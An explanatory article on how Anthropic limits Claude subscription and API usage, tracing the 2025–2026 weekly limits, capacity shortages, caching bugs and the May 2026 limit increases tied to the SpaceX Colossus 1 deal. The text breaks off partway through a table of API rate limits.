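# The 2026 increases in Claude usage limits and the Colossus 1 compute deal

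## How Claude usage is limited, and how the limits began

Claude is a family of AI models from the American company Anthropic. Individuals mostly use it through a monthly subscription, which covers both chat and Claude Code, a coding agent that reads, writes and runs software over many steps. Developers can also connect their own programs to Claude through an application programming interface (API) and pay for what those programs use. Anthropic caps both kinds of use. On 6 May 2026, it raised several of these caps and announced that it would rent all of Colossus 1, SpaceX's data center in Memphis. By then, demand had outgrown Anthropic's own capacity. The company continued to change the limits until the end of October.

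### Why a flat price needs a cap

A language model handles text in tokens, units of roughly a short word or part of one. Each token takes time on a chip, and customers ultimately pay for that time. Anthropic's *Maximizing the value of your Claude Code sessions* divides the work into two phases. In the first, prefill, the model processes the whole request, including its standing instructions, the conversation so far and any files. In the second, decode, it produces the answer one token at a time, so a reply of 200 tokens takes 200 successive runs of the model. Decode takes much more chip time per token, so Anthropic charges roughly five times as much for an output token as for an input token.

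Unlike a chat, where a person reads and types between requests, an agent sends its next request as soon as it has something to add. Each request contains the whole conversation so far. In an example from Anthropic, Claude Code takes five requests to fix one failing test. The first contains the instructions and the user's message, and the model responds with a call to read the test file. The second request adds that file, the third the file under test, the fourth the result of the edit, and the fifth the output of the test run. In a typical turn, the model receives tens of thousands of tokens and generates a few hundred.

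Caching reduces this considerably. If a request begins with the same tokens as a recent one, the server can load the stored result for that part instead of computing it again, at a tenth of the normal input price. Even when cached, a conversation of 100,000 tokens costs as much as 10,000 new input tokens each time the agent takes a step. For subscribers, the cache expires after an hour, so the first message after a longer break can mean processing the entire conversation at full price.

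In June 2025 Anthropic said that a single agent uses about four times as many tokens as a chat, and that a system of several agents uses about fifteen times as many as a chat. In its Claude Code documentation, Anthropic warns administrators that one debugging session can use more than a day of chat does. As of August 2026, the same documentation gives an average cost across companies of about $13 per developer per active day, with 90% of users below $30. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Manage costs effectively* gave an average of $6 a day, with 90% of users below $12. These are API prices, so they show what customers pay, not what the computing costs Anthropic, and company developers may work differently from individual subscribers. Even so, two average days at the 2026 figure cost more than a month of the cheapest paid subscription.

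A flat price can cover some of this if light users offset heavy ones, but not if a subscriber can leave agents running all night without a limit. Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026) suggested that "all-you-can-eat" subscriptions may not last at all once software is doing the consuming. The September 2025 version of Anthropic's *About Claude's Pro Plan Usage* said only that Claude takes a lot of powerful computers to run, and that limits let many people try it for free while heavy users build it into their daily work.

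### The plans

In May 2026 Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude plan* listed three paid plans for individuals. Pro cost $20 a month, or $200 a year. Max 5x cost $100 a month and Max 20x cost $200. A free plan, which still exists, had a smaller allowance.

The labels "5x" and "20x" compare a plan with Pro. When the Max plan launched in April 2025, Anthropic's *Introducing the Max Plan* (2025) offered "5x more usage than Pro" and "20x more usage than Pro" without specifying a period. The message counts that Anthropic published that year match the labels exactly for a five-hour session. A Pro subscriber who kept conversations short could expect around 45 messages, and Anthropic's *About Claude's Max Plan Usage* listed at least 225 and at least 900 for the two Max plans. By December 2025, Anthropic had added "per session" to that page's offer of 5x or 20x more usage than Pro. Its price page, as of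 November 2025, offered 5 and 20 times more usage without that qualification. Subscribers later went to court over what Anthropic had promised with these numbers.

Anthropic's *What is the Team plan?* lists Standard seats for organizations at $25 a month and Premium seats at $125, or $20 and $100 a month with annual billing. A Standard seat allows 1.25 times as much usage per session as the Pro plan, and a Premium seat allows 6.25 times as much. Each member's limits are separate. Larger organizations take Enterprise contracts, which are either seat-based, with a set amount of usage per user, or usage-based, with charges for the amount consumed.

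林 (2026) reported in *Claude更名Ultra，已驗證帳號取消五小時額度限制* that two individual plans were renamed on 30 October 2026. Max 5x became Max and Max 20x became Ultra, at the same prices.

### The five-hour limit and the weekly limit

A subscriber has two allowances running at once. The five-hour limit caps use within one session. Anthropic explains on its current help page (November 2026) that the session starts with the user's first message and that the limit resets in full five hours later. Someone who sends that message at 9 a.m. gets a full allowance again at 2 p.m., however much of the first one they used. The five hours keep running during pauses, so a person who sends a single message at 9 a.m. and only starts work at 1 p.m. can use two full allowances within a couple of hours.

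The weekly limit caps total usage over seven days, in addition to the five-hour session limit. It resets at a fixed day and time that Anthropic assigns to the account, regardless of when the person subscribed or started working. Once a subscriber has used up the weekly allowance, starting a new five-hour session doesn't provide more usage. Max and Ultra subscribers also have a separate weekly limit for Fable, Anthropic's most capable public model. Anthropic's current plan table lets them use up to half of their weekly allowance on Fable.

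Chat on the web, the desktop app and Claude Code all draw on the same allowances, so coding leaves less for chat. Anthropic reserves the right to adjust these allowances at its discretion to manage capacity. It did so in spring 2026, when it reduced how much Pro and Max subscribers could use per session at busy hours.

Because the limits track computing work, there is no set number of messages in a session. Anthropic's *Usage limit best practices* lists what makes one prompt draw more than another:

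- the length of the message, of the attached files and of the conversation so far;
- the model, and the effort level, which governs how much the model works through a problem before it answers;
- tools such as web search, and tasks with several steps, such as running code or browsing websites.

Conversation length is the easiest of these to overlook. Anthropic notes in its Claude Code documentation that even a short question late in a day-long session uses up allowance for everything that came before it. The choice of model can matter as much. In January 2026 Anthropic advised Enterprise customers with premium seats to use Sonnet, its mid-range model, for everyday work, because the larger Opus 4.5 consumed their weekly limit faster.

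Subscribers can track both allowances as progress bars in their settings. When they reach either limit, work stops unless they have turned on usage credits. They can wait for the reset or upgrade, which applies the new plan's limits right away. Switching models helps only if the limit applies to a single model. Anthropic's *Manage usage credits for paid Claude plans* describes usage credits as pay-as-you-go pricing at standard API rates. With credits on, requests continue until the money runs out or the user reaches a monthly spending limit they have set. When Claude Code is using credits, its cache lasts five minutes by default instead of an hour, so resuming work after a break of more than five minutes costs more.

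Two recent additions make reaching a limit less disruptive. Some accounts have a "limit reset", which refills the session or weekly allowance on demand. Anthropic is also gradually introducing a "wrap-up allowance" in Claude Code, which applies up to once a week on Pro and can apply at every five-hour limit on Max. Since 30 October 2026, Ultra accounts that Anthropic has verified have had no five-hour limit.

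### Limits on the API

A Pro subscription does not include use of the API, where customers pay for every token. Anthropic therefore has no flat price to protect there, but it does have to guard against too many requests arriving at once. Anthropic's *Rate limits* sets per-minute caps on requests, input tokens and output tokens for each class of model. These caps apply to a whole organization, however many people or programs use its account.

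These allowances refill continuously, using a method called a token bucket (these "tokens" are not units of text). An organization with a limit of 2,000,000 input tokens per minute gets back about 33,000 every second, up to the maximum. It never waits five hours for a reset, but a short burst can exceed the limit even when the total for the minute is within it. For example, Anthropic may enforce a limit of 60 requests per minute as one per second.

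A program that exceeds a limit receives error code 429, usually with the number of seconds to wait before trying again. For most software this means a short delay.

Input that the server reads from its cache does not count towards the input limit. In Anthropic's example, an organization with a limit of 2,000,000 input tokens per minute can process 10,000,000 in total if 80% of its input is cached. Agents gain the most from this rule because their requests consist largely of repeated conversation. For output, Anthropic counts the tokens the model produces, not the maximum the program requested.

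How high the limits are depends on the organization's usage tier, which Anthropic assigns from its usage history and account standing. The tiers also cap monthly spending. For Claude Opus 5.5, the standard figures in November 2026 were:

| Usage tier | Monthly spend cap | Requests per minute | Input tokens per minute | Output tokens per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $500 | 4,000 | 2,000,000 | 400,000 |
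| Build | $1,000 | 10,000 | 5,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Scale | $200,000 | 13,000 | 10,000,000 | 2,000,000 |

New organizations may begin in an Evaluation tier, below Start, and the largest customers negotiate a Custom tier. The spend cap is much harsher than the other constraint, because an organization that reaches it loses access until the first day of the next month, unless it moves up a tier or Anthropic raises its cap sooner.

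This scheme is recent. In October 2025 Anthropic had four numbered tiers. Customers reached Tier 1 by buying $5 of credit, Tier 2 with $40, Tier 3 with $200 and Tier 4 with $400, and the monthly spending cap rose with the tier from $100 to $5,000. The June 2026 version of Anthropic's *Our approach to rate limits for the Claude API* still described automatic advancement up to Tier 4, but by July the same page listed Start, Build and Scale. The API increases of May 2026 therefore applied to the numbered tiers.

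### The weekly limits of August 2025

Until the summer of 2025, Anthropic relied almost entirely on the five-hour limit to restrict usage. Max subscribers also had a guideline of 50 sessions a month, or up to 250 hours, but Anthropic called it a flexible benchmark and enforced it case by case. A session limit does little to restrict continuous use. A 30-day month has room for 144 back-to-back sessions, almost three times the guideline, and an agent, unlike a person, can use them all.

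On 28 July 2025, Anthropic announced weekly limits for Pro and Max, starting on 28 August. It estimated that they would affect less than 5% of subscribers, based on current usage. In the announcement, quoted in Willison (2025), Anthropic wrote that some of the biggest enthusiasts were running Claude Code "continuously in the background, 24/7". It called these uses remarkable but said that a few were very costly to support, with one user consuming "tens of thousands in model usage on a $200 plan".

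The email to subscribers, which thebestmoshe posted on Hacker News in *Claude Code weekly rate limits*, added a second reason. Anthropic had found people sharing accounts and reselling access, against its policies. The email also announced two weekly limits, one overall and one for Claude Opus 4, then the company's largest model. The five-hour limit stayed the same. VentureBeat reported that subscribers who ran out could buy more usage at standard API rates.

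Anthropic did not say how many of the 5% were breaking its rules rather than just busy, and commenters on Hacker News doubted that so many people were sharing accounts or running agents overnight. One commenter ran a single instance of Opus for about five hours a day, four days a week. A counting tool valued this at about $120 a day at API prices, or about $1,800 for the month so far, on a $200 subscription. This is one person's estimate, but if it is roughly right, ordinary full-time use of the best model was already worth far more at API prices than the subscription price. Others objected to losing a tool they worked with every day for a week, and to having no display of how much usage they had left.

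Anthropic expressed the new limits as the hours of use that most subscribers could expect per week. The table lists these alongside its session estimates from the same summer. The session estimates for Claude Code come from a July 2025 Anthropic help page.

| Anthropic's estimates, summer 2025 | Max 5x | Max 20x | Max 20x as a multiple of Max 5x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per month | $100 | $200 | 2 |
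| Chat messages per five hours | 225 | 900 | 4 |
| Claude Code prompts per five hours | 50–200 | 200–800 | 4 |
| Hours of Sonnet 4 per week | 140–280 | 240–480 | 1.7 |
| Hours of Opus 4 per week | 15–35 | 24–40 | 1.1–1.6 |

The upper figure for Sonnet exceeds the 168 hours in a week. Futurism's *Claude Code Red* noted this and suggested that several workers on a team might split the hours. But Anthropic had just called account sharing an abuse, so the figure more likely refers to one person running several instances of Claude Code in parallel.

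The last column shows that Max 20x gave four times as much usage as Max 5x per session, as the names implied, but less than twice as much per week, for twice the price. From August 2025, "20x" was therefore a poor guide to weekly usage.

These hours don't reflect today's limits. Anthropic gave them for Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, neither of which remains in its current API tables, and it has since changed the weekly allowances. By January 2026, it had doubled the weekly allowance for Premium seats on the Team plan when it made Opus 4.5 the default model there. For individuals, Anthropic's *What is the Max plan?* now gives only a multiple, five times Pro's usage every five hours and every week, and Anthropic gives no number for Pro.

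## Early 2026: demand outgrows capacity

Anthropic's run-rate revenue was about $9 billion at the end of 2025. A run rate is a projection, usually the latest month's revenue multiplied by 12 (Willison, 2026). It reached $14 billion by 12 February, and on 6 April Anthropic (2026) announced that it had passed $30 billion. Monthly revenue had thus grown from about $750 million to more than $2.5 billion in little over three months. The number of business customers spending more than $1 million a year doubled to over 1,000 in less than two months. On 6 May, Ji still gave the run rate as over $30 billion in *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*, but it was probably well above that by then, because Anthropic later said it had crossed $47 billion during the month.

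Revenue is only a rough guide to computing demand, because subscribers pay a flat price. Anthropic was gaining both subscribers and customers who pay by the token. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) attributes the influx first to Claude Code's popularity and then to the company's dispute with the US Department of Defense. Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out lethal autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. The Trump administration designated the company a "supply-chain risk", and many people switched to Claude from ChatGPT and other rivals.

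In April, Anthropic admitted that consumer growth had hurt reliability and performance for free, Pro, Max and Team users, especially at peak hours. Ji put the recent uptime of Anthropic's core services at around 99.1%, which amounts to almost 80 hours of downtime a year.

### The end of the holiday bonus

The year's first dispute over limits followed a temporary increase. Anthropic's *Holiday 2025 Usage Promotion* (2025) doubled the five-hour and weekly limits for Pro and Max subscribers from 25 to 31 December. In January, developers complained that they were reaching their limits much sooner, even on light tasks. Some had analyzed their own log files and concluded that their allowance had shrunk by tens of percent.

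Anthropic denied that it had tightened limits, according to Techzine's *Claude developers concerned about usage limits*. The company said the bonus had used computing power that business customers left idle over the holidays, and that limits had since returned to normal. This fits much of the evidence, since users who had the bonus would have seen their allowance halve between the last week of December and the first week of January. But Techzine also reported complaints from business accounts, and the end of the bonus can't explain those because it never covered the Team and Enterprise plans. Some users suspected that a recent version of Claude Code was wasting tokens, and a few said that going back to an older one helped. Anthropic investigated and said it had not found a structural error.

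### The promotion of 13 to 28 March

In March, Anthropic again offered extra use at times when it had spare chips. Its *Claude March 2026 usage promotion* (2026) doubled the five-hour limit except from 5 to 11 a.m. Pacific time on weekdays. The excluded hours, 30 of the 168 in a week, run from 8 a.m. to 2 p.m. in New York and through the afternoon in western Europe, when people in both places are at work.

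The offer ran from 13 to 28 March and covered the free, Pro, Max and Team plans, but not Enterprise. It applied automatically in chat, Claude Code, Cowork (a similar tool to Claude Code for general office work) and the Excel and PowerPoint versions of Claude. The extra usage did not count towards the weekly limit.

Anthropic needs enough chips for its busiest hours. At other times some of them sit mostly idle, but Anthropic still pays most of their cost. If a subscriber runs a long coding job at 8 p.m. instead of 8 a.m., the job uses idle hardware and leaves room for someone else in the morning. Doubling the evening allowance gives the subscriber a reason to wait. The bonus was also exempt from the weekly limit. Otherwise, people who normally use up their weekly allowance would only have run out sooner.

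The method only works for jobs that can wait. A programmer who needs an answer during the working day can't easily put off the question until evening. Some of the extra use at night is also work that nobody would have done in the morning, so it keeps idle chips busy without reducing demand at peak hours.

### The peak-hours reduction

On 26 March, two days before the promotion ended, Anthropic reduced how much people could use Claude during those same weekday hours. Thariq Shihipar, an engineer who works on Claude Code, announced on X that people on the free, Pro and Max plans would now use up their five-hour limits faster between 5 and 11 a.m. Pacific time on weekdays. His post, reproduced in MacRumors' *Claude Code Users Report Rapid Rate Limit Drain, Suspect Bug* (2026), did not mention Team or Enterprise plans. Weekly limits stayed the same, and he described the change as a shift in how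 usage was spread over the week.

Shihipar expected about 7% of users, particularly on Pro, to reach session limits that they would not have reached before. For Max 20x, the share was around 2%, according to the technology news site PiunikaWeb (2026). Shihipar wrote that Anthropic had made Claude more efficient to offset part of the reduction, and that users could make their sessions last longer by moving large background jobs to quieter times.

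He gave no figure for how much faster the limits would run down, so suppose, for illustration, that usage in busy hours counted one and a half times. A Pro subscriber starts a session at 9 a.m. Pacific time on a Tuesday. They usually use 20% of the allowance per hour, which would last until the reset at 2 p.m. From 9 until the busy period ends at 11, they use 30% an hour, or 60% in total. The rate then falls back to 20%, so the remaining 40% lasts until 1 p.m., and they wait an hour for the reset. If they had started at 11, the allowance would have lasted all five hours. If they had started at 6, with the whole session in the busy period, it would have run out at 9:20.

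Because the weekly limit did not change, the missing hour of work is still available later in the week. This helps people who can work in the evening or leave an agent running overnight. But someone who codes only during New York office hours and never gets near the weekly limit gets less for the same price.

Anthropic does not publish user figures, so it is hard to convert the 7% into a number of people. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) cites an estimate from the traffic-measurement firm Similarweb that the Claude app had 20 million monthly users at the end of February. Seven percent of that would be 1.4 million, though the two counts may not cover the same people. Many users chat only occasionally, so the share was probably well above 7% among Pro subscribers who code on weekday mornings.

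The way the reduction was announced also annoyed people. TechRadar's *Claude is limiting usage more aggressively during peak hours* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had advertised the temporary doubling from the official Claude account, but an engineer announced the reduction from his own account. Many customers would probably never hear of it. Anthropic had also stated in the promotion's terms that usage in the weekday window would remain unchanged, and that limits would return to standard levels at all hours after 28 March. The reduction meant that neither statement was still true for people on the free, Pro and Max plans.

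### Sessions that ran out in minutes

Complaints had started on 23 March, three days before Shihipar's post. Max subscribers said that work that used to fit into a five-hour session now used up the session's limit in one or two hours. MacRumors reported that one Max 20x subscriber's usage meter had gone from 21% to 100% on a single prompt. Koetsier, in *Anthropic*, described a user on a $100 plan who had used 37% of a session's limit on one request for a basic database program. Reddit users discussed refunds and asked whether Anthropic had quietly changed how it measured usage.

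The peak-hours reduction can't explain the worst of these cases. Anthropic estimated that it affected very few Max 20x subscribers, and the busy-hours rate would have had to be enormous for one prompt to use 79% of the largest allowance on sale. Shihipar thought bugs might explain some of the extreme reports, and he suspected cache misses, in which the server no longer has the stored result for a long conversation.

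A month earlier, in late February, Anthropic had confirmed that a caching fault introduced the day before was draining limits too fast, PiunikaWeb (2026) reported. The company issued a fix and reset the limits of all Claude Code users. This time, Anthropic took much longer to find a fault.

### What Anthropic admitted, fixed and denied

At the end of March, a user claimed to have found two caching bugs that could make tokens cost up to 20 times as much. One affected the standalone version of Claude Code, and users could avoid it by installing the program another way. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that the other affected resumed sessions and that the only remedy was to use an older release. Lydia Hallie, a product lead at Anthropic, called the investigation the team's top priority.

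She gave her findings in early April. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude Code's usage drain comes down to peak-hour caps*, the two main causes were the tighter limits at peak hours and sessions with contexts of up to one million tokens. She said Anthropic had fixed some bugs, but none had charged users for too many tokens.

Long contexts are a plausible cause. At API prices, a step in an 800,000-token conversation costs as much as 80,000 new input tokens while the conversation is cached. If the cache expires during a long break, the next step costs as much as 800,000 new input tokens. A single short message can then use a visible share of a session's limit even when nothing is broken.

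Hallie therefore advised Pro subscribers to choose Sonnet 4.6 over Opus 4.6, which used up limits about twice as fast. She also advised them to lower the effort level for light tasks, cap the context, and start new sessions rather than resume old ones. Many who replied felt she was blaming them. One, Alex Volkov, summed up the message as "you're holding it wrong". Another, Derya Unutmaz, canceled his Max subscription and accused the company of dishonesty, according to PiunikaWeb (2026).

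On 12 April, cmaster11 (2026) raised the complaint on the forum Hacker News in *Pro Max 5x quota exhausted in 1.5 hours despite moderate usage*. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied, again naming cache misses in very long contexts as a cause, and said that Anthropic was considering a default context of 400,000 tokens instead of a million. He also gave a cause that Hallie had not listed, which was that a "surprisingly large number of users" had installed plugins or background automations that consumed tokens without their noticing. He wrote that his team had ruled out faults in the model and the software around it, but was still investigating and did not trust its own metrics.

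Eleven days later Anthropic changed its account. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a fault in that surrounding software. After a session had been idle for more than an hour, its cache had expired, so Claude Code was supposed to delete the model's older reasoning once so that resuming took less computation. Instead it kept deleting reasoning on every later turn. Claude lost track of why it was doing things, and the altered requests no longer matched the cache, so the server had to process them at the full rate. Anthropic believes these cache misses led to the reports of fast-draining limits. It released the faulty version on 26 March and fixed it on 10 April.

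Hallie's statement may still be correct in a narrow sense, because the fault did not miscount tokens but made Claude Code send requests that were actually more expensive. Subscribers would have seen their usage rise faster in either case.

The fault appeared on the day Shihipar announced the peak-hours reduction, so anyone who noticed a drop that week could have been affected by both. But the fault can't explain the complaints of 23 to 25 March, which came before it. Long contexts and plugins may account for those. Shihipar gave no starting date for the reduction, so it may also have been in force already.

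### Models that use more tokens

Even when working correctly, Anthropic's newer models used a lot of tokens, and its attempts to reduce this went badly. When it brought Opus 4.6 to Claude Code in February, it set the default effort to high. The model sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen, using correspondingly more tokens. On 4 March Anthropic lowered the default to medium. In its own tests, this made Claude slightly less intelligent but much faster on most tasks, and it helped users' limits last longer.

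Users noticed the loss in quality more than the saving. Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, published an analysis of how Claude's behavior changed between late February and early March. She found that Claude was reading fewer files before editing and making more mistakes that a person had to correct. Cherny replied that she had probably misread part of the data, because Anthropic had stopped displaying the model's full reasoning. Anthropic nevertheless restored the high default on 7 April and later called lowering it "the wrong tradeoff".

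Opus 4.7, released on 16 April, posed a similar problem. It is wordier than its predecessor, which makes it better at hard problems. But it also uses more output tokens, which are more expensive than input tokens. Anthropic added a standing instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words or fewer. It removed the instruction on 20 April, after a broader set of tests showed a 3% drop on one evaluation. Opus 4.7 now runs by default at an effort level above high. Each of these corrections improved the answers but raised token use again.

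Many users believed that Anthropic was deliberately making Claude worse to save computing power. The company wrote that it never intentionally degrades its models. No direct evidence contradicts this, and users' complaints about delays were a real reason to lower Claude's reasoning effort. But shorter reasoning also reduces the load on Anthropic's chips, whatever the motive. Gergely noted in *Did capacity shortages turn Anthropic hostile to devs?* how convenient this was for a company that had struggled with capacity for months.

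On 23 April Anthropic reset usage limits for all subscribers. It told Fortune that demand had stretched its infrastructure, "particularly at peak hours", but maintained that the problems in Claude Code had specific technical causes. The two explanations are compatible. The reset restored some of the usage subscribers had lost but did not help those who had already canceled.

### Rationing by plan and by price

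Anthropic also limited who could use Claude and on what terms. On 4 April it stopped third-party coding tools from using Claude subscriptions, which pushed their users towards paying by the token. It also moved its Enterprise pricing towards charging for usage, and Nolan cites an analyst who thought this could triple the cost for heavy users. Anthropic released its largest model, Mythos, only to a select group of companies. It cited the model's hacking abilities, but some observers suspected that the company lacked the chips for a wider release.

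In another experiment, Anthropic's price tables on 21 April showed Claude Code as included in both Max plans but not in Pro, the cheapest paid plan. Zitron (2026), in *Anthropic (Briefly) Removes Claude Code From $20-A-Month "Pro" Subscription Plan*, found that Anthropic had also briefly changed its support pages to describe Claude Code as part of Max only. For a new customer, this would have raised the price of the cheapest subscription with Claude Code from $20 to $100 a month.

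Amol Avasare, Anthropic's head of growth, said the change was a small test on about 2% of new individual sign-ups and did not affect existing subscribers. Willison did not believe the 2% figure, since everyone he had talked to saw the new price table and the Internet Archive had already saved a copy. Anthropic could have shown the table to everyone and applied it to only a few, though that would be a strange way to run a small test. Willison also found it odd that Cowork stayed on the Pro plan, since it is essentially the same agent under another name.

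After public objections, Anthropic put Claude Code back in the table. In explaining the test, Avasare said that usage had "changed fundamentally" since Anthropic designed the plans, which The Decoder took as a sign that the plans no longer matched how people work with Claude. Revenue from a $20 plan designed mainly for chat now had to cover the cost of running agents.

Other companies were short of chips too. The Decoder noted that OpenAI and GitHub were restricting services or pausing new sign-ups. Nolan thought Anthropic was in the hardest position, having grown much faster than it probably expected. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later said Anthropic had planned for far less growth. OpenAI took advantage of Anthropic's shortage. On 27 March, the day after Shihipar's post, it reset the limits of its coding agent, Codex, on every plan. In an internal memo, OpenAI's revenue chief called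 Anthropic's failure to secure enough computing power a "strategic misstep".

Some new customers were still losing access in early May. Gergely reported that a developer on the Pro plan had lost Claude Code days after subscribing, the same week Anthropic ended the peak-hours reduction for Pro and Max.

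## 6 May 2026: the three changes and what each did

Anthropic announced the increases on the morning of 6 May at Code with Claude, its developer conference in San Francisco. Willison covered the keynote minute by minute in *Live blog* (2026). Ami Vora, Anthropic's chief product officer, said API traffic had grown 17-fold in a year and there would be no new model that day. At 9:12 she announced higher limits for Claude Code and the API, along with the deal to use all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center. Eight minutes later Willison wrote that the deal was almost the only news so far.

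Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* lists three changes:

- Anthropic doubled Claude Code's five-hour limit on the Pro, Max, Team and seat-based Enterprise plans.
- It ended the peak-hours reduction in Claude Code for Pro and Max.
- It raised the API rate limits for Claude Opus models.

The weekly limit stayed where it was until the following week.

The Decoder's *Anthropic taps SpaceX's Colossus-1 data center for 220,000 GPUs to power Claude* wrongly reported that the five-hour limits would double "within a month". Anthropic expected to have the chips "within the month", but it described the three changes to the limits as "all effective today". Schoon's *Claude Code is getting higher usage limits, doubled for most users* gave the correct date, and on 12 May Anthropic's *Code w/ Claude SF 2026 recap* (2026) described the higher limits as live. Axios'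 *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* reported that Anthropic would "lift" the five-hour caps, which could mean removing them, but they remained in force at twice the old level.

Free users got none of the three changes. Like Pro and Max users, they had been under the peak-hours reduction since March, but Anthropic announced its end only for the two paid plans. Schoon called the free plan the only one without an upgrade, which overlooks Enterprise customers who pay for what they use. Those customers had little to gain because they have no included allowance to double. Anthropic also excluded both groups by name from the 13 May increase in the weekly limit, in *Claude Code May–August 2026 weekly limits promotion* (2026).

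Anthropic mentioned only Claude Code when describing the first two changes, although chat draws on the same allowance. It did not explain whether subscribers who never use Claude Code also got twice the allowance.

### What had grown 80-fold

At 1 p.m., Vora moderated a conversation with Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president. Dario Amodei said the SpaceX deal was meant to raise limits for Pro and Max subscribers, according to Ars Technica's *Anthropic raises Claude Code usage limits, credits new deal with SpaceX* (2026). He explained that Anthropic had run short because it had planned for anything from slight to tenfold growth in a year, but its annualized first-quarter figures showed "80x growth per year in revenue and usage", as CEOInterviews' *Dario Amodei on company growth* quotes him. VentureBeat adds that he called this pace "just crazy"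 and "too hard to handle".

Annualizing a quarter's growth means assuming it continues for four quarters. If revenue triples every quarter, it grows 81-fold (3 × 3 × 3 × 3) in a year, so Amodei's figure means revenue and usage roughly tripled between January and March. He made the same connection in another interview, summarized by CEOInterviews, and said revenue grew just over threefold that quarter. The published run rates are consistent with this. Tripling the $9 billion run rate at the end of 2025 gives $27 billion, which is between the $19 billion VentureBeat reports for March and the $30 billion Anthropic announced on 6 April.

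The number changed as others repeated it:

- Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic grew 80-fold in a single quarter*, has the annualized figure in the text but not in the headline. Growth of that size within one quarter would have taken the run rate from $9 billion to $720 billion.
- Digital Today reported that revenue and usage had grown 80-fold from a year earlier. Revenue would then have been running at about $340 million a year in spring 2025, but it had already reached $1 billion in December 2024. Vora's 17-fold rise in API traffic, which really is a comparison with the year before, doesn't fit either.
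- gentic news, in *Claude Code Doubles Usage Limits After 80x Growth Surge*, turned it into growth in the number of Claude Code users, which Amodei had not mentioned.

Comparing 80-fold growth with 10-fold also makes the shortage look bigger than it was, because these are annual rates and only one quarter had passed. VentureBeat's statement that the company had outgrown its forecasts by a factor of eight is true only of the annual rates. Tenfold growth in a year is about 1.8-fold in a quarter, which would have brought the run rate to $16 billion by the end of March. The actual figure was probably around $27 billion, about 70% above the top of Anthropic's range. If usage grew in step with revenue, demand for computing also exceeded the most Anthropic had planned for by about 70%.

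A gap of 70% is enough to explain the rationing of March and April, and it is much easier to close with new chips than an eightfold gap. But another quarter at the same two rates would have left demand at 2.8 times the plan. Amodei said that Anthropic was working to get more capacity and would "pass that compute on to you as soon as we can".

### The doubled five-hour limit

On 6 May, Anthropic doubled the amount a subscriber could use in five hours but left the weekly limit unchanged. Anthropic does not publish either limit as an amount, so the figures here are hypothetical. If a plan allowed 10 units of work per five-hour session and 100 per week before the change, ten full sessions would use up the weekly limit. After the session limit doubled to 20, five full sessions would use it up.

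The table shows how this affected subscribers with different habits. Those who work "up to the cap" have more to do than even the doubled session limit allows.

| Subscriber's week | Units used before | Units used after |
|---|---|---|
| Nine sessions of 8 units each | 72 | 72 |
| Three sessions up to the cap | 30 | 60 |
| Five sessions up to the cap | 50 | 100 |
| Seven sessions up to the cap | 70 | 100 |
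| Ten sessions up to the cap | 100 | 100 |

Anyone with up to five intense sessions a week, including the person with three, gets the full benefit. With six or more, the weekly cap reduces the gain, and at ten there is no gain. The subscriber in the first row works a lot but also gains nothing, because they never reached the session cap.

Doubling the session limit mainly helped people who work in bursts. A developer who uses Claude Code heavily on Mondays and Thursdays and little on other days would have hit the old session cap twice a week with most of the weekly allowance unused. The change also addressed the most common complaint of the spring. In April, a Max 5x subscriber wrote on Hacker News that a session's quota had run out in an hour and a half. At the same rate of use, the doubled limit would have lasted three hours.

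The heaviest users had the same weekly total but could use it faster. Someone who keeps agents running day and night starts a new session every five hours. At 10 units per session, the tenth and last session of the week begins 45 hours after the first. At 20 units, the fifth and last begins after 20 hours. This helps a person with a deadline, who has to wait for fewer resets. But a subscriber can now also use up a week's allowance in less than a day and then have to wait six days for more.

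The benefit probably differed between the two Max plans too. By Anthropic's estimates from the summer of 2025, Max 20x allowed four times as much use as Max 5x per session, but only about 1.7 times as much Sonnet 4 per week. Using the invented figures of 10 units per session and 100 per week for Max 5x, Max 20x had 40 per session and about 170 per week. A Max 20x subscriber could therefore use just over four full sessions before reaching the weekly limit, and just over two after the session limit doubled. Anthropic has changed the weekly allowances since then, so the ratio may have been different by May 2026. If it was similar, Max 20x subscribers, who paid the most, were the most likely to find that the weekly limit now restricted them more than the session limit did.

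### The end of the peak-hours reduction

The peak-hours reduction had lasted about six weeks. Anthropic never published how large it was, so we again assume that usage at busy hours counted one and a half times as much toward the limits.

Under that rule, a Pro subscriber with a session cap of 10 units could do only 6.7 units of work per session at busy hours. Removing the rule alone would have raised this to 10, and doubling the cap alone would have raised it to 13.3. Anthropic did both, which raised it to 20, three times as much as the day before. At quiet hours, the amount rose from 10 to 20.

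The Pro subscriber in the March example, who started at 6 a.m. and ran out at 9:20, would now have half the allowance left when the session reset.

The combined increase at busy hours depends on how much the reduction had cut the allowance. VibeCodeHQ (2026) claims, without giving a source, that the cut was up to half, in which case the combined increase was up to fourfold. Whatever the true rate was, the busy-hour allowance more than doubled for Pro and Max. It doubled for Team and seat-based Enterprise customers, since the reduction does not seem to have applied to them.

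Neither change raised the weekly limit, which soon began to matter for people who work in the mornings. A Pro subscriber who fills one session every weekday from 6 to 11 a.m. Pacific time previously used 6.7 units per session, or 33 a week, a third of the weekly cap. Each session now allows 20 units, so five of them use the entire cap of 100. A subscriber who had never reached the weekly limit could now reach it on Friday morning.

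Removing the busy-hour reduction would have affected few people on its own. Anthropic had expected the reduction to affect only about 7% of users, and the doubled cap would have made that share smaller. Even with the reduction still in place, the doubled cap would have given the subscriber in the example more usage at busy hours than before March.

The May changes, however, were harder for Anthropic to support than the December and March bonuses, which had used idle chips. In May Anthropic allowed more use at all hours and removed the reason to put work off until the evening. Both add to the load when the chips are busiest, so Anthropic needed either more chips or more efficient models to keep the service running.

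### Higher API limits for Opus

The third change raised the per-minute limits on input and output tokens for Opus, Anthropic's largest generally available model at the time. The Decoder reproduced the figures for all four usage tiers, and the multiples are calculated from them.

| Usage tier | Input tokens per minute, before → after | Multiple | Output tokens per minute, before → after | Multiple |
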